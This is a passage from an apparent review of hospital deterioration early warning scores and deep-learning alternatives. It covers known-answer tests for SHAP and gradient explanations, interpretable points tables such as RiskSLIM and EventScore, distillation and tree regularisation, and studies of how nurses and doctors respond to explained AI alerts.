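Even this kind of recomputation can fail if the inputs differ slightly. When Lockwood and colleagues checked the automatic children's score, seven of the 23,514 breathing scores appeared to be wrong but turned out to be right. The researchers had used the children's ages in months to choose the normal range, while the hospital's software used their ages in days. Because a difference like this can mislead people checking a table look-up, anyone checking a deep model needs the exact values it received, including every copied or averaged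 one.

### What can still be checked at the bedside

The most useful check a clinician can still make is whether the inputs are right and current. Without knowing how the network works, a nurse can compare the displayed respiratory rate with the patient's actual rate, and use a time stamp to see whether the latest blood pressure is ten minutes or nine hours old. But the display has to show the values the model used, not only the ones in the chart. In the pDEWS validation, where half the blood pressures were missing, the values the model used would often have differed from those in the chart.

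A clinician can also check whether the direction of each effect makes sense. If the display shows that a respiratory rate of 32 lowered the predicted risk, the result is worth investigating. The explanation may be wrong, or the model may have learned from patients whom staff had already treated. A sensible direction is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the explanation is plausible.

Some displays list contributions that should add up to the score. Suppose the average risk is 0.04 and a patient's contributions are:

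- respiratory rate, +0.20
- pulse, +0.12
- systolic pressure, +0.07
- temperature, −0.02

A doctor can confirm that the total, 0.41, matches the risk on the screen. It would still match if the program had swapped the labels for respiratory rate and temperature. Similarly, all four rows of the toy heart-rate table added up to 40, although they ranked the readings differently. A mismatch can also occur without a fault, because many programs calculate contributions on the log-odds scale, where a risk of 0.41 is −0.36, and because a list of the top ten inputs leaves out the rest.

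The last check is to correct a value and see how the score moves. Suppose a nurse recounts a patient's breathing and corrects the rate from 32 breaths a minute to 22, and the predicted risk drops from 0.41 to 0.24. Unlike the other checks, this one runs the network, so it gives evidence of how the model responds to that change in that patient. The drop of 0.17 differs from the listed contribution of 0.20 because the contribution compares 32 with a reference input, while the correction compares it with 22. The software has to replace any copies of the wrong value in later hours, or the score will barely move.

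None of these checks verifies the network's calculation. A model that gives far too much weight to the time of day could still have correct inputs, contributions that add up and point in sensible directions, and a reasonable response to a corrected respiratory rate.

### A test with a known answer

Developers can test an explanation method, though not the network, on a score whose correct explanation is already known. NEWS2 is a good candidate. On saturation scale 1, the total is a plain sum, so no vital sign affects the points given for another. If a program replaces absent signs with values from other patients on the ward, varying each sign independently, then adding one sign always changes the expected total by the same amount, whichever signs came before it. Its Shapley value is therefore

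contribution = the sign's points − the average points for that sign on the ward

The table applies this to the patient with a score of 7. The ward averages are invented and add up to 2.2.

| Measurement | Points | Ward average | Correct contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Oxygen saturation | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Air or oxygen | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
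| Pulse | 2 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Consciousness | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Temperature | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Total | 7 | 2.2 | 4.8 |

A tester would run the explanation program on the NEWS2 formula with the same ward data and compare the results with the last column. Any program meant to calculate these Shapley values should match that column. KernelSHAP should match almost exactly, because it fits a linear regression and the score is a sum.

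Even these correct answers might surprise a doctor. Pulse and respiratory rate scored 2 points each, but pulse ranks higher because fast pulses are less common on this ward. Breathing room air scored no points but contributes −0.4 because some other patients need oxygen. On a respiratory ward where half the patients were on oxygen, it would contribute −1.0 for the same patient.

The tester has to choose the reference input before deciding what counts as a pass. TimeSHAP replaces absent readings with average readings, which is different from averaging the points. In the test data of Lashen and colleagues, the averages were a pulse of 79, a respiratory rate of 18, a systolic pressure of 122, a saturation of 99% and a temperature of 36.7 °C. Each of these earns 0 points. If the reference is an alert patient on room air with those readings, the correct contributions are the points on the chart,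 and they add up to 7 instead of 4.8.

Saturation scale 2 is a harder test because its points depend on whether the patient is on oxygen. According to the scoring table in *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units*, a saturation of 97% scores 3 points on oxygen and 0 on room air. If a patient at 97% on oxygen is compared with a reference of 90% on room air, which scores 0, changing the saturation adds 0 points before the change to oxygen and 3 after it. Its Shapley value is the average, 1.5. Changing to oxygen adds 2 or 5 points, depending on the order, so its value is 3.5. The chart gives 3 points to saturation and 2 to oxygen. Both divisions add up to 5 and are correct by their own rules, but they rank the two measurements in opposite order.

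Gradient methods fail even on the easy version. The temperature score jumps from 0 to 1 between 38.0 °C and 38.1 °C and is flat on either side. The slope is zero at 38.3 °C, as it is for every other reading in the example, so gradient times input assigns zero to all seven readings. Integrated gradients also fail because nearly all the inputs they sample fall on flat stretches, so the contributions add up to about 0 instead of 7.

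We can't infer much from this failure about how gradient methods work on an LSTM, whose output changes smoothly. A fairer test would replace each jump in the score with a short, steep ramp. If integrated gradients samples the ramps densely enough, it should give each vital sign its own points minus the reference patient's points for that sign.

Passing the test shows that the explanation program's labels match the columns, its signs are correct and its reference input is the documented one. These checks matter because a shifted column could attribute one vital sign's effect to another on every patient's display. Passing doesn't show that the program can explain an LSTM, whose output isn't a simple sum of the latest readings.

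Developers could make the test harder while still knowing the correct answer, for example by using a score equal to the current NEWS2 total plus its change since breakfast, which equals twice the current points minus the breakfast points. In the example, the current pulse should then contribute 3.4. If the pulse scored no points at breakfast and the ward average was the same, the breakfast reading should contribute +0.3, because starting below the average makes the rise larger. A method that attributed the score only to the latest readings would fail this test.

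Training an LSTM to reproduce such a score would be closer to real use, but the known answer would be less certain to hold for the LSTM. The LSTM might match the score on real patients but not on the unrealistic charts an explainer creates, so a correct explanation of the LSTM could differ from the known answer.

Lashen and colleagues came fairly close to running the known-answer test. Their models used the same seven inputs as NEWS but learned from patients' outcomes rather than the NEWS total, so the correct ranking of the inputs was unknown. In their decision trees, temperature had a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.018, consciousness 0.003 and supplementary oxygen 0.000, although NEWS gives 2 points for oxygen.

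The zero evidently means that either the trees treated oxygen differently from NEWS or the SHAP program missed its effect. Only 2.2% of the test observations came from patients on oxygen, which would make any average small, but a correct SHAP program run on NEWS itself with the same test data would still have given oxygen a mean absolute contribution of about 0.09 points. Consciousness, which was abnormal about as rarely, would have had about 0.12. Running the program on NEWS as well would have helped to show whether the trees or the program caused the zero. The trees may also have had good reason to ignore oxygen, since the researchers counted patients with no oxygen record as breathing room air. The trees predicted deterioration better than NEWS, with an AUROC of 0.778 against 0.682, so a difference from NEWS isn't necessarily a mistake.

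### A deep score beside its hand-computed relative

Clinicians who can't recompute a deep model's score can still compare it with one they can calculate by hand, such as SOFA. DeepSOFA makes this comparison unusually direct because it uses the same variables as SOFA. Shickel, Loftus and colleagues (2019) used hourly intensive care data to train one version of the network in Florida and another in Boston, then tested each on the other hospital's patients. On the Florida patients, DeepSOFA's AUROC for death in hospital was 0.90.

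The researchers compared DeepSOFA with two uses of SOFA. One converted the total into a risk of death using published rates and scored 0.79. The other related the hourly totals to deaths in individual patients and scored 0.85. This second method therefore removes more than half of DeepSOFA's apparent advantage over the published rates, though only about a third on the Boston patients. The remaining advantage suggests that the network uses information in the hourly values that SOFA's fixed bands and worst-of-the-day rule discard.

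In one published case, SOFA and DeepSOFA gave different risk estimates for a 25-year-old woman with cystic fibrosis who was in intensive care after a procedure on a lung abscess. On the second day she needed more oxygen and her chest pain worsened, but her vital signs stayed fairly steady. The SOFA estimate remained at about 5%, while the DeepSOFA estimate rose to 50–80% as her breathing became more laboured and doctors inserted a breathing tube. She died after a cardiac arrest, 112 hours after entering the unit.

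Shickel and colleagues chose this case to demonstrate the system, and one patient can't show how often such a warning is right. Mechanical ventilation is among DeepSOFA's inputs, so part of the rise may have followed the doctors' decision to insert the tube.

DeepSOFA's and SOFA's estimates of the risk of death aren't on the same scale. Among patients who survived, DeepSOFA's average estimate was 20–40% and SOFA's was below 5%. Among those who died, the averages were 60–90% and 20–30%. In a group where one patient in ten dies, even the low ends of DeepSOFA's ranges would give an average prediction of 24%, more than twice the true rate. If a doctor sees 30% from DeepSOFA and 4% from SOFA, both figures may be typical of a survivor, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean the scores disagree. Comparing whether each score has crossed its own alarm threshold would avoid this problem.

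### A network that predicts the hand score

Comparing a network's output with a hand-calculated score means less when the network uses that score as an input and is trained to predict it. In *Let Sleeping Patients Lie, avoiding unnecessary overnight vitals monitoring*, Tóth, Meytlis and colleagues (2020) trained an LSTM to identify patients whom nurses needn't wake for observations. The study drew on more than two million hospital visits. The network's inputs include past vital signs, age and MEWS, and it predicts whether MEWS will reach 7 or more overnight. Because MEWS is both an input and the basis of the prediction target, agreement between the network and MEWS doesn't independently support either.

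The LSTM's AUROC was 0.966, compared with 0.960 for logistic regression on the latest observations alone. The difference is small, but Tóth and colleagues calculate that the simpler model would let patients sleep undisturbed on 7% fewer nights. At the least cautious of their three thresholds, the network would let patients sleep on half of all nights and misclassify 2 nights in 10,000 as stable. That error rate is low partly because unstable nights are rare; the network missed 1.29% of them.

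The study's strength is that it examines the network's mistakes. In the test data, the network wrongly classified 132 nights as stable. In 77% of these, MEWS only just reached 7, and in two cases it reached 10. The readings from the previous three days showed no visible warning. A heart-rate monitor set to alert staff above 110 beats a minute would have caught 113 of the 132. This analysis gives a ward more to act on than a ranking of the vital signs would, because it shows what kind of patient the network misses and suggests a safeguard.

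A nurse can also check a prediction about MEWS by hand the next morning, provided someone took the observations. Once a hospital starts letting patients sleep through the nights the network predicts will be stable, nobody takes observations on those nights, and most of the network's mistakes would go unrecorded. To keep counting these mistakes, the hospital would have to wake a random sample of these patients or monitor them without waking them.

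### When the two scores disagree

A score calculated by hand is a limited check on a deep model's score. If only one raises an alarm, the hand score can't settle which is right, because the deep model was bought to detect some cases the hand score misses. The deep score seems to add little when both raise an alarm, since the nurse would have called for help anyway. Agreement also isn't strong confirmation when both scores rely on the same readings, because a miscounted respiratory rate can raise them together.

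The best reply is that a hospital can count the disagreements and find out what happened to the patients. The heart-attack study by Kwon and colleagues contains the figures for doing this. It sorted 10,723 patients into risk groups using both the network and GRACE, an older score that doctors can work out without a neural network. "Low" stands for a risk of death in hospital below 1%, "intermediate" for 1–3% and "high" for more than 3%. The two methods put 4,316 patients in different groups:

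| GRACE | Network | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Intermediate | 258 | 5 | 1.9% |
| Low | High | 45 | 5 | 11.1% |
| Intermediate | Low | 1,946 | 9 | 0.5% |
| Intermediate | High | 304 | 24 | 7.9% |
| High | Low | 390 | 0 | 0% |
| High | Intermediate | 1,373 | 22 | 1.6% |

In all six rows, the share of patients who died falls within the range for the network's group and outside the range for GRACE's. This is good evidence for trusting the network over GRACE when they differ, and it can be obtained without understanding the network's weights. The patients also came from hospitals whose data weren't used to train the network. Two of the rows contain only five deaths each, so their percentages are rough.

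A doctor who had already calculated GRACE would also have learned something if the network rated the patient high-risk too, even if the immediate response stayed the same. Of all the patients whom GRACE rated high-risk, 9.5% died, compared with 15.4% of those whom the network also rated high-risk.

Counting is harder for ward deterioration, because most events are transfers to intensive care and an alarm can prompt a transfer. If a team answers an alarm and prevents an arrest, the record shows an alarm with no event. A hospital can reduce this problem by first running the deep model silently, as Lockwood and colleagues did with the automatic children's score. It can then follow up the patients whom only one of the scores would have flagged.

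It also takes time to collect enough cases. Suppose that in one year of a silent trial, only the deep model raises an alarm for 240 patients, and 24 of them deteriorate. The estimated rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 14%. That would show that these alarms aren't noise, but it probably wouldn't be enough to compare surgical patients with medical ones, or one ward with another.

The 7.9% death rate among patients whom GRACE rated intermediate and the network rated high gives doctors a tested estimate for patients whose scores disagree in that way, which neither score provides by itself. But the rate still describes a group, so it doesn't show whether a particular patient will die or which reading to worry about.

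## Could a score that people can calculate do the job instead?

A hospital that runs a deep model alongside a hand-calculated score has to decide what to do when the two disagree. It could avoid this problem by using a single score that staff can check, if one exists that is nearly as accurate as the deep model. Candidates include NEWS2 and scores whose points a computer chooses using hospital records.

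### The argument for starting simple

Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers of high-stakes tools should build models people can understand from the start. She treats an explanation of a complicated model as a second, simpler model. If the simpler model matched the original for every patient, the hospital could use it instead. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong for some patients, and staff can't tell which ones.

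Rudin argues that accurate models need not be complex. Her claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful inputs, where simple and complex methods often perform about equally well if the data are carefully prepared. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more from interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose.

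The Rashomon effect makes importance rankings unstable, but it also makes Rudin optimistic about finding simple models. If the records allow many different models that are about equally accurate, at least one of them is probably simple. This doesn't guarantee that a good points table exists for ward deterioration, so someone has to look for one.

Staff can also correct for what a simple model leaves out. If a patient suddenly needs more oxygen, a doctor who knows that NEWS2 ignores the amount can treat the patient as sicker than the score indicates. With a deep model, the doctor can't tell whether the score already reflects the increase. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. It ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not know this.

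### The argument from history

Gonem, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration*, give the main reason to doubt that a short table is enough: NEWS2 is simple enough for a paper chart, but it discards detail and trends that an electronic record keeps. TEWS became more accurate as it received more readings, up to 48 hours' worth, which supports their argument.

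A points table can also use the patient's history, with a line such as "pulse at least 20 higher than yesterday: 2 points". But someone has to think of each line, and a short table has room for only a few. A deep network can learn patterns that nobody listed, such as a particular combination of rising pulse and falling blood pressure over six hours. The disagreement is therefore about how much accuracy depends on the unlisted patterns, which researchers can measure.

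### Learning the points from records

Hammoud, Prasanna and colleagues (2021), in *EventScore*, automated the whole process of making an early warning score:

1. For each vital sign or blood test, a program finds the cut-points that best separate patients who had an event from those who didn't.
2. Each range between cut-points becomes a yes-or-no input.
3. Logistic regression gives each range a weight. A penalty called the lasso pushes the weights of unhelpful ranges to zero, so they drop out of the table.
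4. The score is the sum of the weights for the patient's latest readings.

The clinician has a table much like the NEWS2 chart, though the weights needn't be whole numbers. The table is completely faithful to the model because the model only adds up the table's weights.

EventScore predicted deaths in a Boston intensive care database with an AUROC of 0.840, using only the inputs of MEWS, which scored 0.790. Ordinary logistic regression on the same inputs scored 0.822, so most of the gain came from fitting the weights to the data and the rest from dividing the readings into ranges. The comparison with MEWS favours EventScore because Hammoud and colleagues trained it on patients from the same database. They didn't compare it with a deep network.

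Their table also lowers the predicted risk for a score of 14 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which means slightly reduced consciousness, but not for the normal score of 15. They couldn't explain this. A deep model could easily contain a similar quirk, but a doctor can find this one by reading the table.

AutoScore, which Hammoud and colleagues describe, ranks the inputs with a random forest, divides their values at preset percentiles and fits a logistic regression. It uses each measurement's average over 24 hours, so a pulse that climbs steadily from 70 to 110 looks the same as a constant pulse of 90. It is designed to make one prediction after a day in intensive care and doesn't monitor patients continuously.

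RiskSLIM, which Rudin helped to develop, searches for a table that people can add up in their heads. Every input gets a whole number of points from −10 to 10, and the program minimises

average prediction error + λ × number of lines in the table

If λ is 0.01, a line stays only if it reduces the average error by at least 0.01. Finding the best table is hard because 20 candidate lines allow about 3 × 10²⁶ different tables. Rounding the weights of an ordinary regression is quicker but can ruin the model. For instance, three weights of 0.4 would all become 0.

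One RiskSLIM table for predicting rearrest has five lines, each worth 1 point or −1, and a strip that converts the total into a risk. A total of 0 means a 26.9% risk and a total of 2 means 73.1%. A similar table for deterioration would give staff an estimated probability, which NEWS2 doesn't provide.

*FasterRisk* (2022) produces a collection of good tables within minutes. It tries multiplying the weights before rounding them, so that with a multiplier of 5 the three weights of 0.4 become 2 points each. Doctors can then choose among the tables, for example by rejecting one that gives points for a measurement their ward seldom takes. Because several tables are equally good, doctors also have reason not to treat the one they choose as a list of the true causes of deterioration.

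### Copying a deep model

Another route is distillation, which trains a simple model to imitate a complicated one. Developers run the deep model on many patients, then fit a small decision tree or points table to its predictions instead of to the patients' outcomes. Because few patients deteriorate, the predictions can be easier to learn from than the outcomes. For example, predicted risks of 0.30 and 0.02 distinguish two patients even if neither deteriorated.

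The clinician has a simplified copy of the network, but the network itself still triggers the alarm. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* that nothing in ordinary training encourages a network to behave like a small decision tree, so the copy usually has to oversimplify.

A simple copy can also match a network's predictions while using different inputs. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race because their model did. Rudin argues that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history. Similarly, a copy of a deterioration model could rely on oxygen saturation when the network relies on respiratory rate.

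Developers usually report how often the copy and the original agree, which can be badly misleading when events are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients will deteriorate, and a deep model raises 500 alarms, of which 80 are true. NEWS2 would have caught 55 of those 80 patients, so the hospital bought the deep model to catch the other 25. Each copy in the table agrees with the deep model on 95% of patients, and any alarms it raises beyond the deep model's are false.

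| Simple copy | Deep model's alarms repeated | Extra alarms | Patients on whom the two differ | Events caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never raises an alarm | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Finds the obvious cases | 250 | 250 | 500 | 55 |
| Raises alarms too readily | 500 | 500 | 500 | 80 |

The second copy is the most likely to mislead a buyer. It raises a reasonable number of alarms and catches more than half the events, but it misses all 25 patients who justified buying the deep model. Simple copies are prone to this failure because the patients NEWS2 misses tend to have readings that cross no obvious threshold. Even a copy that agreed with the deep model on 99.75% of patients could miss all 25, since they are only 0.25% of the total.

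A hospital should therefore check how many of the deep model's true alarms the copy repeats, especially among patients whom the existing score misses. If the copy repeats most of them without adding many extra alarms, the hospital may not need the deep model. If it misses many of them, staff shouldn't use it to explain those alarms.

### Training a network that a small tree can imitate

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, tried to make the imitation easier by changing the network. During training, a program repeatedly fits a decision tree to the network's yes-or-no predictions and counts how many questions the tree asks about an average case. The network then has to minimise

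prediction error + λ × average number of questions

In this method, called tree regularisation, a larger λ favours networks that a smaller tree can imitate. Training depends on how a small change in the network's weights would affect the number of questions, which can't be calculated from a decision tree. A second, small network therefore learns to estimate the number of questions from the first network's weights, and training uses the slope of that estimate.

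Wu and colleagues tested the method on GRUs that made hourly predictions for 11,786 intensive care patients with sepsis. The table shows the AUROC for death in hospital and the average number of questions in the imitating tree across the five outcomes the models predicted. For the ordinary decision tree, the AUROC is the tree's own.

| Model | Average questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision tree | 15 | 0.702 |
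| Most accurate GRU, no tree penalty | 15 | 0.760 |
| Larger GRU, no tree penalty | 19 | 0.733 |
| Larger GRU, λ = 70 | 12 | 0.736 |
| Larger GRU, λ = 5,000 | 5 | 0.655 |
| Larger GRU, λ = 8,000 | 3 | 0.530 |

A moderate penalty made the larger network easier to imitate without reducing its accuracy. But the network whose tree had only five questions, about as many as a nurse could use from memory, did worse than plain logistic regression (0.698). Wu and colleagues emphasise that at small tree sizes their method beat the usual penalties on network weights by 0.05 to 0.1. That is an advance in training, but a hospital would still get more accurate predictions from logistic regression than from the network with the five-question tree.

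The clinician would use the tree, but the GRU figures in the table are for the network. In tests, the tree's predictions matched the network's 81% of the time for death in hospital and 88–93% of the time for the other four outcomes. Some of this disagreement may be unavoidable, because the tree works from the patient's readings without the network's memory of earlier ones.

The trees were still useful for auditing. A sepsis specialist found the tree for mechanical ventilation sensible because it used measures of breathing. The tree for mortality gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk and some with organ failure a low one. This led to hypotheses about missing variables.

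The 2019 paper adds a version with a separate small tree for each group of patients, such as surgical and non-surgical. This lets the network keep more of its complexity, and a clinician has to follow only the tree for the patient's own group. NEWS2 does something similar, to a lesser extent, with its two oxygen scales.

### What simplicity costs in accuracy

Most published comparisons test a new model against an old score calculated by hand. *MultiCardioNet* summarises a review by Linnen and colleagues of six such studies, in which staff had to assess 4.9 patients to find one true case with statistical models and 7.1 with points scores. In *Deep Learning–Based Early Warning Systems in Hospitalized Patients*, the deep model VC-MAES had an AUROC of 0.865, against 0.804 for NEWS. These comparisons favour the newer models but don't show whether the gain came from better weights, more inputs,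 the patient's history or the depth of the network.

Some studies allow a partial separation. In *Prediction cardiovascular deterioration in a paediatric intensive care unit (PicEWS)*, Stein, Carter and colleagues (2025) started from pSOFA, the children's version of SOFA, and added information in stages. The table compares their results with those of three studies discussed earlier. The outcomes and patients differ, so the gains are only roughly comparable in size.

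| What changed | Patients | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees instead of NEWS, same seven readings | Abu Dhabi inpatients | 0.682 | 0.778 |
| Separate weights for the parts of pSOFA | London children | 0.715 | 0.814 |
| Trend and variability added, still logistic regression | London children | 0.814 | 0.842 |
| Blood tests, frailty and other illness scores added, still boosted trees | Salford emergency admissions | 0.904 | 0.956 |
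| LSTM instead of boosted trees | Sadanandan's intensive care patients | 0.749 | 0.760 |
| Neural network instead of boosted trees, same seven readings | Abu Dhabi inpatients | 0.778 | 0.756 |

The Abu Dhabi models used one set of observations at a time, so none of their advantage over NEWS came from earlier observations. Logistic regression did worse than NEWS, at 0.654, probably because it assumed that risk only rises or only falls as a reading increases. Both fever and a low temperature are dangerous, and the regression gave temperature a weight of almost zero, although it was the most important input in the boosted trees. A points table avoids this problem by giving points at both ends of the range. Lashen and colleagues didn't test a points table with weights learned from these data, and it might have recovered much of the gap.

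*Machine Learning Models for the Early Real-Time Prediction of Deterioration* also compared models on the same inputs, in this case four vital signs from intensive care. A neural network scored 0.81 and logistic regression 0.76. The models predicted a score of at least 2 on qSOFA, a short bedside version of SOFA. Because qSOFA is calculated partly from vital signs the models were given, the result may not carry over to predicting deaths or transfers.

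*Richer inputs.* In Salford, extra inputs raised the average precision of the boosted trees from 0.39 to 0.70, compared with 0.12 for NEWS. Adding nurses' triage notes to a language model trained on clinical text raised its average precision from 0.66 to 0.92. No points table can use a free-text note. But staff took blood tests only when they saw a reason to, so some of the gain may reflect their concern. The inputs also included the main diagnosis. Watson and colleagues state that they used only admission data, but hospitals often finalise diagnosis codes after discharge, so a buyer should check when the diagnosis became available.

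In the London study, the trend and variability of past readings added 0.028 without a neural network. Gonem and colleagues obtained a larger gain over NEWS2 in Nottingham with logistic regression on 38 inputs, including the change since the last reading and the average and spread of the last five. Their score is called DEWS but is unrelated to the Korean and Oxford models of the same name. Its AUROC for death or transfer to intensive care within a day was 0.906, compared with 0.857 for NEWS2. DEWS also recorded oxygen in six levels instead of two, so past readings don't account for the whole gain.

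The Nottingham team also had doctors read patients' notes, and the doctors found 347 episodes that needed a change in treatment. With thresholds set for equal specificity, both scores caught 315 of these, the new score alone caught 12, NEWS2 alone caught four, and both missed 16. The new score's larger benefit was fewer false alarms. With thresholds set for equal sensitivity, it raised a false alarm on 29.0% of observation sets, compared with 43.2% for NEWS2.

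A clinician can see how this regression uses the patient's history. In the version trained on the doctors' judgements, a fast pulse adds less to the risk if the patient's average pulse was already fast. Once the inputs are prepared, a person could do the 38 multiplications in about six minutes, at ten seconds each, compared with an estimated 20 months for pDEWS. Six minutes is too long for every ward round but short enough for investigating a surprising alarm.

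*A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (Joshi, Wood and colleagues, 2026) used another weighted sum, a Cox model, which estimates how likely an event is at each moment. Its inputs included blood tests, frailty, and the minimum, maximum and trend of vital signs over 12 hours. At a hospital in Wigan, 60% of its red alerts were correct, compared with 16% of alerts from NEWS2 scores of 7 or more. The paper reports comparable recall, but it set the red threshold to maximise precision and left NEWS2 at its standard threshold. A fairer test would compare the two at the same recall. Boosted trees and ordinary logistic regression did worse than NEWS2 in Wigan, which suggests that data preparation and the definition of a correct alert can matter more than the type of model.

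The evidence for depth is the weakest. Stein and colleagues tried LSTMs and convolutional networks, but boosted trees did best, with an AUROC of 0.949 on the full set of inputs. The trees' inputs summarised each vital sign's history by its average, spread and slope. The team tested on only about 175 children, and small datasets tend to favour simpler methods. Even so, deep networks beat boosted trees only narrowly in Sadanandan's data and did worse than them in Abu Dhabi.

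### Where a simple score is enough

A score that staff can add up by hand is reasonable when they have only a few vital signs and little patient history, as in hospitals without electronic records, during computer failures, and in a patient's first hours on the ward. The Nottingham score needs at least three sets of observations for some of its inputs, and TEWS had little advantage on the first day. Hospitals can also improve a hand-computed score for a particular group. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* reports an AUROC of 0.796 for a score designed for frail older patients, against 0.732 for NEWS, although the two scores didn't differ significantly for life-threatening events.

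A ward with electronic records can do better by having the computer add trends to the score. The Nottingham results suggest that a weighted sum can remove about a third of the false alarms without missing more patients, and staff can still trace the score to its inputs. Some of the useful history is also easy to read from a chart. In *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) found that the highest respiratory rate and the lowest systolic pressure of the past 24 hours were among the four most important inputs to their boosted trees. A learned points table could include both.

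Hand calculation isn't enough when a hospital wants the fewest false alarms and has many inputs to draw on. The eCARTv5 model uses 97 inputs. In 1.77 million admissions, its AUROC was 0.834, compared with 0.775 for an older version based on logistic regression and 0.766 for NEWS. At the high-risk thresholds, eCARTv5 caught 38.6% of deteriorations and 14.2% of its alarms were true, compared with 28.0% and 9.9% for NEWS. These results support using more inputs and flexible curves, but they don't show that a deep network is needed, because eCARTv5 isn't one.

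A deep model for ward patients should therefore have to beat a weighted sum with trends, tested on the same patients, before a hospital gives up a score it can check. Rudin similarly proposes that organisations introducing a black-box model should have to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. DeepCARS raised about half as many alarms as MEWS at equal sensitivity, but that comparison can't show how much of the reduction a weighted sum with trends would also have achieved.

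## Do explanations help bedside staff make better decisions?

A hospital may still prefer a deep model to a score its staff can check, especially if the model raises far fewer false alarms. The developer will probably supply an explanation with each alarm, and clinicians generally say they want one. Researchers have less often asked whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) narrowed their search to 274 papers on health care. They rejected 84 for having no study with users and another 39 for not evaluating the explanation. Only 82 met all their criteria.

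### What clinicians ask for

A year before Tonekaboni's FIT method appeared, *What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) reported interviews with ten doctors at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The interviewers asked the intensive care doctors to imagine an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient who hadn't worried them.

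The doctors saw an explanation mainly as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which variables the prediction was based on, how certain the model was and what change in the patient had raised the risk. They would tolerate a less accurate model if they knew its limitations. Under time pressure, they didn't find examples of similar past patients appealing. They also wanted explanations they could act on. Naming the patient's age, for example, doesn't help if staff would do the same at any age. Most of the doctors already knew about machine learning, and the sample included no nurses.

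Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven nurses and seven doctors from Australian intensive care units and showed them a tool that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient will trigger the hospital's early warning score. For each patient, the participants saw two explanations of the same risk from different methods. In one case, the first method put the vital sign that triggered the alarm at the top of its list, and the second left it out.

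This conflict bothered the participants surprisingly little. They said they would examine the patient anyway, and some pointed out that different reasons can lead to the same decision. They cared more about whether the alert was right. Ten wanted useful data, such as trends in vital signs, rather than routine facts, such as length of stay. Seven wanted explanations to be short and optional, and six wanted to see the level of certainty or the potential for bias.

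Their tolerance makes sense if an explanation only prompts a visit to the patient. But Rahman and colleagues chose cases in which the alert was correct, and ward staff don't know whether an alarm is correct when it sounds. If they use the explanation to decide which alarms to dismiss, the accuracy of the list matters a great deal. One senior doctor preferred a method because it fitted what they already believed, which shows that the method was plausible to them, not that it was faithful to the model.

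The study describes differences by seniority but not by profession. Junior staff may need explanations more, but only two of the 14 participants raised this point, and the published quotation is from a senior nurse talking about juniors.

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, compared three explanations of a model's prediction for one heart-failure patient. The model had estimated the patient's risk of a sudden worsening from seven blood values. The explanations were a SHAP bar chart; a table of counterfactuals, which are changes to the inputs that would have lowered the predicted risk; and an anchor, a short rule stating which values were enough for a high-risk prediction. Twelve of the 15 participants ranked the SHAP chart first, two chose the anchor and one chose the counterfactuals. Participants liked being able to take in the chart's bars at a glance.

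Several participants misread the explanations. Six initially thought the rows of the counterfactual table showed a sequence over time. One cardiologist warned that a row with higher haemoglobin might lead someone to give a transfusion, which would be the wrong treatment. When the interviewers asked what the SHAP chart showed about the prediction's accuracy, nine participants gave positive answers. But a SHAP chart contains no information about accuracy, since the contributions add up in the same way whether the prediction is right or wrong. Only two participants were nurses, too few to compare with doctors.

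### Alerts that repeat what staff know

The clearest comparison of nurses and doctors comes from *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System* (Ginestra, Giannini and colleagues, 2019), a survey about real sepsis alerts at a Philadelphia teaching hospital over six weeks in 2016. After each of 362 alerts, the researchers sent questionnaires to the nurse and the "provider" (a doctor or advanced practitioner). Within six hours, 180 nurses and 107 providers had replied.

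| Reply within six hours | Nurses | Providers |
|---|---|---|
| Believed the patient had sepsis at the time of the alert | 13% | 40% |
| Found something new on responding | 24% | 13% |
| Did not change their view of the sepsis risk | 55% | 62% |
| Said the alert changed management | 30% | 9% |
| Found the alert helpful | 42% | 16% |

Nurses may have gained more because the alert affected their work differently. A nurse can count more frequent observations as a change in management, while a doctor may count only a new drug or test. *Clinician perception of the effectiveness of an automated early warning system*, an earlier report from the same survey, supports this reading. Staff who found the alert helpful mentioned closer monitoring and better communication within the team. Staff who didn't find it helpful complained about irrelevant findings and abnormalities they already knew about.

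The figures depend on what staff remembered and chose to report, and only half of the nurses and 30% of the providers replied. The answers may also depend on which system staff were asked about. *Clinicians Are Skeptical of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis* describes a survey about an older alert, and management changed in about half of patients after that alert.

Ginestra and colleagues didn't compare alerts with and without explanations, but their results suggest a limit on what a ranking of vital signs can add. A nurse who has just recorded a pulse of 130 learns little from a display that names the pulse. Haas and colleagues found a similar problem in a study that included cardiologists. Ten of the 15 participants complained that the anchor was too simple or added little, and one doctor said, "I don't need the AI to restate it."

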